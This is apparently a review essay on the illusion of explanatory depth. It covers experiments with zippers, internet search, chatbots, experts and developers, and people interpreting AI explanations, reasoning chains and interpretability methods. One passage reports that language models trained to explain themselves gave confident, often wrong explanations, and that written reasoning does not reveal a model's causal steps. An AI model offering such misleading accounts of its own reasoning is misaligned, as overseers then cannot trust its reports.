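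The third experiment, with 244 people, tested whether people might be claiming to understand because they feel they should, or rating how understandable the phenomenon is instead of how well they understand it. Sloman and Rabb told some people that such phenomena are easy to understand and others that they are hard. They reasoned that people would feel less pressure to claim to understand something hard, and that people who were really rating understandability would respond to the hint. Hearing that scientists understood a phenomenon raised ratings by about as much in either case. In the fourth experiment, Sloman and Rabb shortened the descriptions and reminded people that a description is not an explanation, and ratings still differed by 0.2 points.

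In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan tested the same prediction in China, which they describe as a collectivist society, and found the predicted effect. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on an American view of the individual.

*Too humble for words* argues that this confusion probably causes the original illusion, and that people think they understand zippers because they are implicitly aware that somebody does. Sloman and Rabb's effects, between 0.2 and 0.6 points, are large enough to explain a good part of the usual drop if they carry over to household devices. But their participants were rating things they had never heard of, and their ratings were near the bottom of the scale. Most people have used a zipper for years, and an experimenter could hardly persuade them that nobody understands it.

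If people overrate their understanding because they mistake other people's knowledge for their own, it is unclear why they overrate their knowledge of capital cities less, since other people know capitals at least as well as they know how zippers work. Perhaps people make this mistake in both cases but notice it sooner with capitals. The illusion would then depend both on this mistake and on the lack of a clear end point in explanations.

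### Searching the internet

Sloman and Rabb's result for secret explanations suggests that access to knowledge matters, and the internet gives people access to a great deal of it. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on the internet's effects. In the basic procedure, some people looked up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, while others answered the same questions without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated fields, such as the weather. The people who had searched rated themselves higher. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

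People who search the internet for explanations also read them, and reading alone could raise their confidence. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same ones without searching. The searchers still rated their ability to explain higher. Two of the four experiments showed that pictures on the web pages did not cause this difference.

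In the last experiment, some people saw a list of search results, with short extracts from each page, before reading the explanations. Although they had not searched, they were as confident as the people who had. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the extracts make the explanations feel familiar when people read them. They compare this to an example from the psychologist Edward Titchener, in which a man glances across a street, stops to look in a shop window, and then crosses with the feeling that he has already done so.

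If a list of extracts is enough to raise confidence, people may be mistaking an easy read for a thorough understanding, rather than mistaking the internet's knowledge for their own. Eliseev (2022) provides further evidence in *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*. Searching for explanations raised people's confidence, but looking up translations and solving word-search puzzles felt laborious and lowered it. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, likewise attribute people's increased confidence to how easily a search engine delivers answers.

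This doesn't fully explain the 2015 results. A preview of a page about zippers can make that page feel familiar, but it has no obvious connection with the weather. Either a feeling of ease carries over from one topic to another, or people count what they could look up as part of what they know, or both.

A higher rating after a search would be justified if people had learned more, so studies need to test what they know afterward. Eliseev found that searching for explanations did not improve learning, and that looking up translations could make it worse. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) found that people who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory. They also expected higher scores on a second test without the internet than people who hadn't used Google expected, but according to The Psychologist, they did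 no better. This shows directly that they overestimated their knowledge of facts, but the original illusion was larger for mechanisms. Pieschl (2021) tested questions that require an explanation and found that people who used the internet were more overconfident than people who didn't, both before and after answering.

People can also gain confidence from a false explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes an experiment in which 149 people who knew little physics watched one of two videos about force. The videos were about equally long and easy to follow. One was correct, and the other taught two common mistakes, that a moving object stores force and that it needs a constant force to keep moving. Without friction, a bicycle would keep moving at the same speed after the rider stopped pedalling. The second mistake fits everyday experience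 because friction slows the bicycle down.

People who watched the false video learned more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas than those who watched the correct one, but they believed just as strongly that they had understood the topic. People therefore could not tell from their feeling of understanding whether the explanation was right. The researchers had expected the false video to be more convincing because its mistakes fit everyday experience, but they found no evidence of this.

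### Learning and solving problems with a chatbot

A chatbot can give people an explanation without making them choose from a list of pages. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know what a search engine or an AI system can easily supply, and predicts that such illusions will increase as access gets easier. The essay doesn't test this, but two sets of experiments are relevant, although neither measures the illusion of explanatory depth.

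In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use a chatbot to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. People scored about three points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

This tests calibration, and the score depends on the person and the chatbot together. Someone could overestimate that score because she trusted a wrong answer from the chatbot, even if she knew she hadn't followed the reasoning. To find out whether people mistake the chatbot's understanding for their own, an experimenter would have to take the chatbot away and ask them to predict their score on similar problems, as Ward did with Google. Programmers who delegate work to AI can likewise overestimate the quality of a program without overestimating how well they understand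 it.

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. Participants learned about a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used the chatbot wrote shorter and less original advice and reported that they had learned less.

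These people seem to have been at least partly aware that their knowledge was shallower, which counts against the prediction that easier access to information always makes people feel more knowledgeable. But the experiments compared one source with another, so both groups may have overestimated how much they had learned. Planting a garden is also mostly procedural, and people judge their knowledge of procedures more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. The quality of someone's advice doesn't show whether she could answer what-if questions about why plants fail.

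A closer test would have people learn how a lock works from the same explanation, given by a chatbot, on web pages or in a printed text. They would then put the source away, rate their understanding, and answer what-if questions, rating their confidence in each answer. If the chatbot group were more confident than the others but no more accurate, using the chatbot would have inflated their sense of understanding.

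### Which causes have experimental support

The best-supported explanation is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. When experimenters directed people's attention to the mechanism, people gave lower first ratings of their understanding, and in Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's experiment their ratings also dropped less after they tried to explain the device. Experiments have also shown that people rate their understanding of something higher after an easy search, or when they hear that scientists understand it. Nobody has shown how much these effects contribute to the illusion about zippers and toilets.

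Experiments also support an abstract frame of mind as an explanation, but it is unclear whether it makes people overconfident at the start or changes how they judge themselves after explaining. The evidence for reflection test scores, memory performance, history courses and the desirability of a topic is only correlational. Researchers also tried to interfere with reflection by occupying people's memory, but the result was uncertain.

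The remedy also depends on the cause. If people are thinking about how to use something rather than how it works, a more precise question may be enough to correct them. The question may not help people who count what a colleague or a search engine could tell them as their own knowledge, until they have to answer without either.

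## Studies of experts and scientists

Training increases people's knowledge of a subject and usually raises their opinion of that knowledge. If their opinion rises faster than their knowledge, experts can overrate themselves as much as beginners do.

### Graduates explaining their own field

In three experiments reported in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people to judge how well they could explain various topics and then write full explanations. The first experiment used familiar topics, and people with more education judged their ability accurately. The second used topics from people's own college majors, and the more educated people overestimated how well they could explain them.

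Repeated rating or the tedium of writing probably can't explain this overestimate, since either should also have lowered educated people's ratings for familiar topics.

Fisher and Keil conclude from the third experiment that graduates don't notice how much detail they have forgotten. A biology graduate, for example, may once have learned how an impulse travels along a nerve. When the voltage across the cell's membrane rises at one point, channels open there and let in sodium, which raises the voltage farther along the nerve and opens the next channels. Each channel then shuts and must stay shut for about a thousandth of a second before it can reopen. Twenty years later, she may remember the sodium and the channels, and remember having understood the whole process, but forget the delay. If asked what would happen without it, she might not realize that the impulse could turn back.

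A graduate's second rating may also be lower because her standard has risen. She has seen what a good explanation in her field looks like, so she may judge her own attempt more harshly than someone outside the field would. What-if questions would help settle this, because a stricter standard wouldn't make her answer them wrongly.

In *Understanding, fast and shallow*, students who had taken courses in Colombian history overrated their understanding of it less than other students did. This may be compatible with the seemingly opposite finding, because those students were still in college and had had less time to forget what they learned.

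### Feeling like an expert

People also make the cruder mistake of claiming to know things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to say they knew invented financial terms, even after allowing for how much they really knew.

The Association for Psychological Science's press release *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 terms. Twelve were real, such as "home equity", and three were invented, such as "annualized credit". In another experiment, the researchers warned 49 people that some terms on a list would be invented. The self-styled experts still claimed to recognize more of the invented terms,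 so they probably weren't just trying to look clever.

To find out whether feeling like an expert causes these claims, the researchers gave some people an easy quiz about famous American cities, which made them feel that they knew a lot about geography. Others took a hard quiz or none. People who had taken the easy quiz were more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. (There is a real Cashmere in the neighbouring state of Washington, but random assignment should have spread the people who half-remembered it evenly across the groups.)

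In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their own studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who actually knew more about a topic claimed less knowledge of invented terms. The effect was modest, and it was strongest among people who considered themselves experts.

People who knew more also judged the terms more automatically and deliberated less. Atir and colleagues suggest that deliberation may create a false sense of familiarity. Someone who ponders "annualized credit" can work out a plausible meaning and then feel that she has seen the term before. Thinking about how a helicopter works, by contrast, tends to lower people's confidence.

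Recognizing a term is much easier than explaining a mechanism, so these studies can't show that experts judge their explanations well. A doctor may know that a disease is fictitious and still overrate her understanding of a real one. But the quiz experiment suggests that a degree may keep making people feel like experts after they have forgotten much of what they learned.

### Practice and schooling

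Lawson's cycling experts made far fewer mistakes than other people when drawing a bicycle. Unlike many graduates, they still used what they knew, and they could discover their mistakes by using the bicycle. A wrongly refitted chain, for example, is obvious at the first turn of the pedals, but a person can misremember how nerves work for decades without any consequence.

This suggests, but does not establish, that current practice with feedback protects people better than past schooling does. Lawson counted errors, while Fisher and Keil compared people's self-assessments with their explanations, so the results are not directly comparable. Neither study varied feedback, and keen cyclists may have been interested in machines before they took up cycling.

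Feedback protects people from overconfidence only about the things it covers. Refitting chains teaches a cyclist where the chain goes, but not why a moving bicycle stays upright. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, even bicycle designers struggle to explain this in depth, because they have improved bicycles largely by trial and error. An experienced cyclist who understands the chain could therefore still badly overrate their understanding of balance.

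A direct test could recruit people who graduated in physiology ten years ago, including some who work with nerves every day and some who don't. Both groups would answer what-if questions about nerves and say how sure they were. If recent practice is what matters, the people who work with nerves should be better calibrated as well as more accurate. The test would need to include questions that come up at work and questions that don't, to see how far any improvement in calibration extends beyond familiar problems.

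### Developers and their own programs

Software developers have practice and feedback, because a program often fails soon after they make a wrong change. In *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig interviewed 17 developers about systems they had worked on. Eleven of the systems had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which is small by commercial standards.

The developers rated, from 0 to 100 percent, how well they still knew their system. They then answered three sets of questions from memory and repeated the rating after each set. One set covered the system's architecture, meaning its main parts and how they fit together. Developers drew a diagram of it and named, for example, the other parts that a certain file relied on. Another set covered the system's history, such as who owned a file and when somebody had last changed it. The last set covered the code itself. For three files,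 developers had to say what the code was for and which data it modified. For one method in each file (a named block of code that does one job), they had to list its inputs, what it returned, and the errors it could raise.

Afterward, the interviewer and the developer opened the system and graded the answers together. The average score was 80 percent. Developers did well on what a file was for, but only 55 to 75 percent of their answers about details of methods were correct, and fewer than half could give a file's size or say when it had last changed. They did better on questions they considered important. They seem to have remembered the purpose of the code and forgotten details they could easily look up.

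Eight developers lowered their overall rating during the interview, eight kept it the same, and one raised it by 5 points. At the start, about as many ratings were above the developer's eventual score as below it, but by the end most were below. Some developers explained that the questions had revealed gaps in their knowledge.

But the drop in the ratings seems to have made them less accurate. Developers who answered four out of five questions correctly may have remembered the one they missed more vividly. However, the score depends on which questions the interviewer asks. With more questions about the inputs of methods, the same developers would have scored lower, and their final ratings might have looked about right.

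Krüger and Hebig also found no significant correlation between self-ratings and scores, either at the start (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank) or at the end (0.03). With only 17 people, the study could reliably detect only a strong relationship, so a moderate one may exist. Four developers admitted they had relied on gut feeling.

Krüger and Hebig repeated the study with 11 data scientists in *What Data Scientists Care to Recall* (2023), and self-ratings rose during the interview. Both studies were small, and neither had a group that rated itself repeatedly without answering questions. Together they give no good reason to expect developers' ratings to consistently rise or consistently fall.

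Most of the questions also covered what was in the system rather than how a change would affect it. The author of the card-payment program could correctly name the file that handles a second attempt, and its inputs, without foreseeing that a shorter wait might charge customers twice. The developers' first ratings were fairly accurate, but they had worked on the code they described. An engineer who has only reviewed a program has had less practice with it and less feedback, so her first ratings may be less accurate.

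### Whether scientists have the illusion

Ylikoski doubts that explaining things for a living makes scientists quick to notice gaps in an explanation. He has no measurements of scientists' overconfidence and presents his reasons as testable hypotheses.

One reason is that journals tell scientists how to present data and methods but not how to present an explanation, so explanations often stay vague. Another is that scientists working at the edge of a field can't check their understanding against an expert's explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, because nobody has a correct explanation yet.

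Scientists also depend on one another. A climate scientist who uses a colleague's model of clouds cannot sense whether the colleague understands clouds, so she has to rely on reputation. Ylikoski points out that scientists have reasons to overstate what they know. Keil is more hopeful about this dependence and credits the success of science to the ways scientists use other people's understanding. The two views are compatible, since deferring to a specialist works well when the specialist understands the matter but badly when everyone assumes that someone else understands it.

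In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett extended this worry to AI, warning that scientists who hand over parts of their research to AI tools may come to believe they understand more than they do. They too offered an argument without measuring the effect. A chemist can use a program's predictions of which molecules will kill a bacterium without knowing why those molecules work, but it would take an experiment to show whether she would then overrate her own understanding.

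Ylikoski also suspects that scientists confuse understanding a theory with understanding the thing it describes. An economist who has spent years mastering a model of inflation may be able to say immediately what happens in the model when interest rates rise. That shows she understands the model, but to show she understands inflation, she has to correctly answer what-if questions about a real economy.

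Ylikoski's remedy is to make explanations more explicit, partly by stating what contrast they are meant to account for. "Why did bread become more expensive?" may mean "Why did its price rise at all?" or "Why did it rise more than the price of rice?" A fuel shortage that raised the cost of both equally could answer the first question but not the second. He also suggests rewriting an explanation as a logical argument to expose its hidden assumptions. He concedes that this won't catch vague filler words. For example, "Stress disrupts memory, so stressed people forget more" is a tidy argument even if nobody can say what "disrupts" means.

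### Prediction without understanding

In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), Keil, Richard Shiffrin and Stephen Stigler argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that mathematical models make this worse because a model that predicts well seems to explain well.

One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s worked out which of three bets was the best: at least one six in 6 throws of a die, at least two in 12, or at least three in 18. The chances are about 67, 62 and 60 percent, so the first bet is the best. For the first two, the calculation is:

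At least one six in 6 throws: 1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.67

At least two sixes in 12 throws: 1 − (5/6)¹² − 12 × (1/6) × (5/6)¹¹ ≈ 0.62

Newton calculated the chances correctly, but his verbal explanation was flawed. He imagined the throws in groups of six and reasoned that the first bet needs a six in only one group, while the others need a six in every group. In fact, the others can be won without a six in every group, because one group can contain two sixes. His argument also ignores how likely a six is, so it would favour the first bet with any dice. But if the dice were loaded to show a six a quarter of the time, the second bet would be better, with a chance of about 84 percent compared with 82 percent for the first. The mistake was hard to notice because his answer was right for fair dice, but asking about loaded dice would have exposed it.

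The essay's longest example is linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. Scientists use it constantly and, according to Shiffrin and colleagues, often draw wrong conclusions about causes from such summaries. The essay illustrates one source of error, Simpson's paradox, with the average number of children per family in Canada in the 1970s.

| Language at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
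|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

French-speaking families were larger than English-speaking ones both in Quebec and in the rest of Canada, but smaller in Canada as a whole. This happened because families in both groups were smaller in Quebec, where 85 percent of French-speaking families lived, compared with 6 percent of English-speaking ones. Someone who saw only the national figures might wrongly conclude that English-speaking families had more children both in Quebec and elsewhere.

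These examples show that capable people can predict or calculate correctly but explain badly. They don't measure how often scientists overrate their understanding, and for that the essay relies largely on its authors' experience that even researchers with good statistical training think they understand regression better than they do.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that an incomplete explanation is not an illusion, because every explanation leaves something out and a scientist who knows this isn't deceived. He would reserve "illusion" for cases such as scientists who ignore contrary evidence or don't realize how narrow their explanation is. He is right about the word, because overestimating one's understanding requires a belief about it as well as a gap in it. One of the essay's own examples supports him. Aircraft manufacturers have equations for the flow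 of air over a wing but still test new wings in wind tunnels, which suggests they know how far to trust the equations.

Heck and the essay also seem to disagree about mathematical models. Heck thinks models help expose illusions because a precise prediction can turn out clearly wrong. In *The Flatland Fallacy*, Jolly and Chang (2018) also recommend models to psychologists. They think psychologists favour theories with only two factors partly because simple theories give a feeling of understanding. Neither paper measures whether scientists who use models judge their own understanding more accurately.

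Much of the disagreement disappears when we ask how a scientist has tested the model. The essay warns that a good fit to existing data can mislead her, and Heck agrees that it isn't enough. He recommends changing one thing and checking that only the matching part of the model changes, which is close to Woodward's idea of an intervention. For example, a model of memory might have one number for how well people remember words and another for how readily they guess. Paying people for every "yes" should raise the guessing number without changing the memory number. If both change, the model doesn't separate memory from guessing as its author thought.

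Heck's other remedy is to preregister predictions, which stops scientists from persuading themselves afterward that they expected the result. Preregistration could also supply the missing evidence about scientists' overconfidence. If scientists recorded how sure they were of each prediction, researchers could later measure their calibration on questions about their own work.

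## Studies of people who are shown explanations of AI models

People who rely on an AI model often can't follow its calculations, so some developers supply an explanation with each of the model's decisions. Reading the explanation may make people feel that they understand the model. Researchers can test whether they do by asking them what the model will do with a new case, then running the model to see if they were right.

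### What an explanation of one decision contains

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the risk that a borrower will miss a payment. One common kind of explanation lists how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered her estimated risk. These amounts, called Shapley values, add up to the difference between her estimated risk and the average.

A very simple model might use only two facts: whether the applicant is self-employed and whether she lives in the country or in a city. It predicts a risk of 60 percent for self-employed people in the country and 20 percent for everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the average predicted risk is 30 percent.

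A self-employed applicant in the country is therefore 30 points above average. The method divides up these points by adding the facts one at a time. Knowing only that she is self-employed raises the expected risk from 30 to 40 percent, and adding where she lives raises it to 60. In the opposite order, living in the country accounts for the first 10 points and self-employment for the other 20. Averaging the two orders gives 15 points for each fact.

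A reader may conclude that living in the country adds 15 points to anybody's risk. She would then expect this applicant's estimate to drop to 45 percent if the applicant moved to a city, but it would drop to 20 percent. The explanation is correct for this applicant, but it doesn't show that the two facts raise the risk only in combination, and a reader can't tell that from one case.

People may not notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a study of several kinds of explanation, people found an explanation easiest when they understood what it stated but had a poor grasp of what it omitted.

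### Rating a loan model and then predicting it

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure of rating, explaining and rating again to explanations of AI models. They tested 40 people from a university mailing list, by video with a moderator, and 107 people who worked alone online. Most had little or no practical knowledge of AI.

The model used seven facts about each applicant to estimate the risk of missed payments. It combined the votes of 100 decision trees (branching sets of simple questions). Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red shading on facts that raised the risk and blue on facts that lowered it. They could also view other requests, or invent an applicant and see the model's estimate.

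After exploring the table, participants wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions, and then saw their results. In six of the questions, they chose which of five ranges an applicant's estimated risk would fall into, and in the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage, and the online group also rated it before seeing any explanations.

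| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Both groups had learned something, since they did better than guessing and their wrong answers tended to be closer to the truth than guesses would be. But neither group could predict the model with any reliability.

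Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group. The online group spent 3.8 minutes exploring the table, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group, and may not have tried hard enough to notice the gaps in their understanding, or people may be more modest when somebody is watching. The two groups also came from different populations, so the comparison can't show why their results differed.

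Answering the questions did not significantly lower ratings in either group, even though most of the answers were wrong. Like the people who drew a bicycle chain around both wheels, participants apparently didn't notice their mistakes as they made them. Many lowered their ratings only after seeing their scores, which suggests they had expected to do better.

The online group's ratings rose by 0.42 points when the explanations appeared. Nobody tested the group beforehand, so the rise may reflect a real gain in understanding. A control group that answered the questions without seeing the explanations would have shown how much people learned from them.

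Technical training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Harmanpreet Kaur and others observed data scientists and machine-learning engineers using tools that explain models with charts. They took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find faults in the data or the model. This is evidence of too much trust in the tools, which is not quite the same as overrating one's own understanding, although either could stop someone from looking further.

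People's ratings of how well they understand AI models also need a comparison. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge compared people's understanding of decisions by algorithms and by human doctors in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. They concluded that people resist medical AI partly because it seems to be a black box and partly because people wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. A patient who says she has no idea how a program recognizes skin cancer may be right, but if she thinks she knows how a dermatologist does it, she may know only that the dermatologist looks at the mole.

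### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Someone can predict a model's output well and still not notice when the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested both abilities in 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model.

The simplest model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Some people saw this formula, and others saw only the prices it produced. Two other groups saw prices from a model that used eight facts about each apartment, and only one of these groups saw its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

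In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. People who saw the eight-fact formula were worst, so seeing the whole formula did not help them when it was too complicated to calculate in their heads.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added the full $350,000 for each bathroom, which made its price far too high. People who had seen a formula corrected this price less than people who hadn't.

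Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, half of the participants were warned that the apartment was unusual. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price when they got no warning, but it made no significant difference when they did.

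Anyone who knows a model's formula can easily work out what it would predict if an apartment had another bathroom. Judging whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 to someone with a one-bedroom apartment takes knowledge of apartments. A person who checks a model's work has to do both, and practice at working out the model's predictions may even distract her from judging whether they make sense.

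### Guessing where a language model will succeed

A language model accepts any text as input, so nobody can explain it by listing what each of a few fixed inputs contributes. People often judge one by trying it a few times and generalizing from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised their estimate.

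In one case, people who saw a model correctly answer a problem about income and saving became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. One model, Llama-2, solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. The inference would have been sensible about a person, since few people learn economics before arithmetic.

To compare eight real models, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to predict how people's beliefs would change. They then scored how well those predicted beliefs matched each model's performance:

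Score for one question = b if the model is right, α(1 − b) if it is wrong

Here b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. This weight is 1 for someone who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, and 99 for someone who relies on it only when she is 99 percent sure. The total is then divided by the highest possible score.

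GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, when α was 1, but the worst, 0.379, when α was 99. At that α, the best score was 0.392, from the much weaker Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about the most capable models when mistakes have serious consequences.

The difference behind that ranking is small. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have put its chance of success on those questions at a little over 60 percent on average. The figure for Alpaca is also just over 60 percent. The finding that people would have expected both models to succeed on questions they failed is better supported. Even this finding depends on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, because participants were judging an unnamed, hypothetical model.

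### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Language models can also explain their answers in words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example of how to test such an explanation. A user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers "yes" because "all aquatic animals swim." The user should then expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether starfish swim. If it answers "no", its explanation has misled her about how it behaves, even though "no" is correct.

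Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this kind of test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. Next they saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again. The table shows how often their predictions were right. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

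| How the question changed | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" or "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| New version written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New version written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New version written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
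| Overall | 61% | 63% |

The explanations improved accuracy by about two percentage points, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The human volunteers' accuracy hardly improved on the questions that language models had written, so Hong and Roth's description of the improvement as consistent seems too strong for that group.

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation never mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

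The gap between confidence and accuracy looks like an illusion of understanding, but the experiment had no group that predicted twice without an explanation. Repetition alone might make people surer of their answers, just as it can lower their ratings of their own understanding. The averages also don't show whether the volunteers were less sure of the answers they got wrong. Researchers would have to score calibration to find out whether people know when they can't predict a model.

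Many researchers save money by having other language models make the predictions. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, far more than they raised people's. On the questions people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. So a model's improvement is poor evidence that a person would improve.

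Newer results with models as predictors are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models of varying strength predicted the behaviour of two others. Ordinary explanations did not help the predictors. After researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Another group reported a positive result in 2026, and the paper suggests that different tasks may account for the disagreement.

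### Reading a model's written reasoning

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain resembles a person thinking aloud, so readers may assume it shows how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in the chain influence later ones.

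Researchers deleted one sentence at a time from a model's text and had the model continue from what remained. If the model's next sentence then differed in meaning from the original next sentence, they counted the original as dependent on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 four-option questions about these dependencies. As a hint, they saw how the new sentence began.

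In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in a week. In its reasoning, the model restates these facts, writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," and soon afterwards writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." That last sentence depends on the "Hmm" sentence, although most readers would probably expect it to depend on the restated facts. Perhaps the model did not need the restatement, because the facts were still in the original problem.

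Participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular answer was right only about 40 percent of the time. Agreement between readers is therefore weak evidence that they understand the model.

How well people expected to do had no significant relationship with their scores. Luck made the scores harder to predict. Their standard deviation was 8.6 points, and it would have been about 6.4 even if everyone had had the same 29 percent chance on each question. But that leaves room for real differences between people, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. People with a good sense of their own ability should have been able to predict some of those differences.

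The test is also narrow. A deletion can change the model's next sentence without changing its method or its answer, which for James is 540 metres. Someone could miss the influence of "Hmm" and still correctly predict what the model would answer if James ran four sprints. Levy and colleagues show that people can't identify the causal steps by reading the model's reasoning, which is a problem for anyone who treats that reasoning as a record of how the model works.

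### When specialists misread the parts of a network

Some researchers study the numbers inside the network instead of the model's own account. One method is to pick a neuron, an internal number that rises or falls depending on the text, and find the sentences that give it the highest values. If those sentences share a theme, the neuron seems to represent that theme.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that such themes did not hold up when they used sentences from another dataset. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. A researcher who used only one dataset could have correctly described the sentences that activated a neuron and still been wrong about which new sentences would activate it, the same mistake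 a reader makes by generalizing from one loan applicant.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings are less prone to the illusion because each neuron it studied helps predict a particular next word and its examples came from at least two datasets. It concedes that the illusion could still occur.

A stricter method is to replace part of a network's internal state with the values it has for a different input and see whether the output changes to match. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that even this method can mislead researchers.

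For example, a toy network takes an input x, computes three internal numbers, A = x, B = 0 and C = x, and outputs 2B + C. A has no effect on the output. B would affect it but is always 0, so the output always equals C.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the sum A + B carries the input. She runs the network on 3, which gives A + B = 3, and wants to raise the sum to 7, its value for an input of 7. She splits the extra 4 equally, so A becomes 5 and B becomes 2. The output is now 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for an input of 7.

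Her prediction was correct, but her explanation is wrong because the network never uses B in normal operation. Similarly, you can flush a toilet by pouring in a bucket of water, but the handle doesn't work that way. She could discover her mistake by testing what happens when she changes C and leaves A and B alone. She would expect no effect, but the output would change.

Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method, but they ask for further evidence that the network really uses the part in question. Other researchers responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). A later paper, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), divides the internal state into parts that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than choosing parts by how strongly they affect the output. In the toy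 network, A + B always equals C, so this approach would not treat them as separate parts.

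## Experiments with programmers and AI-written code

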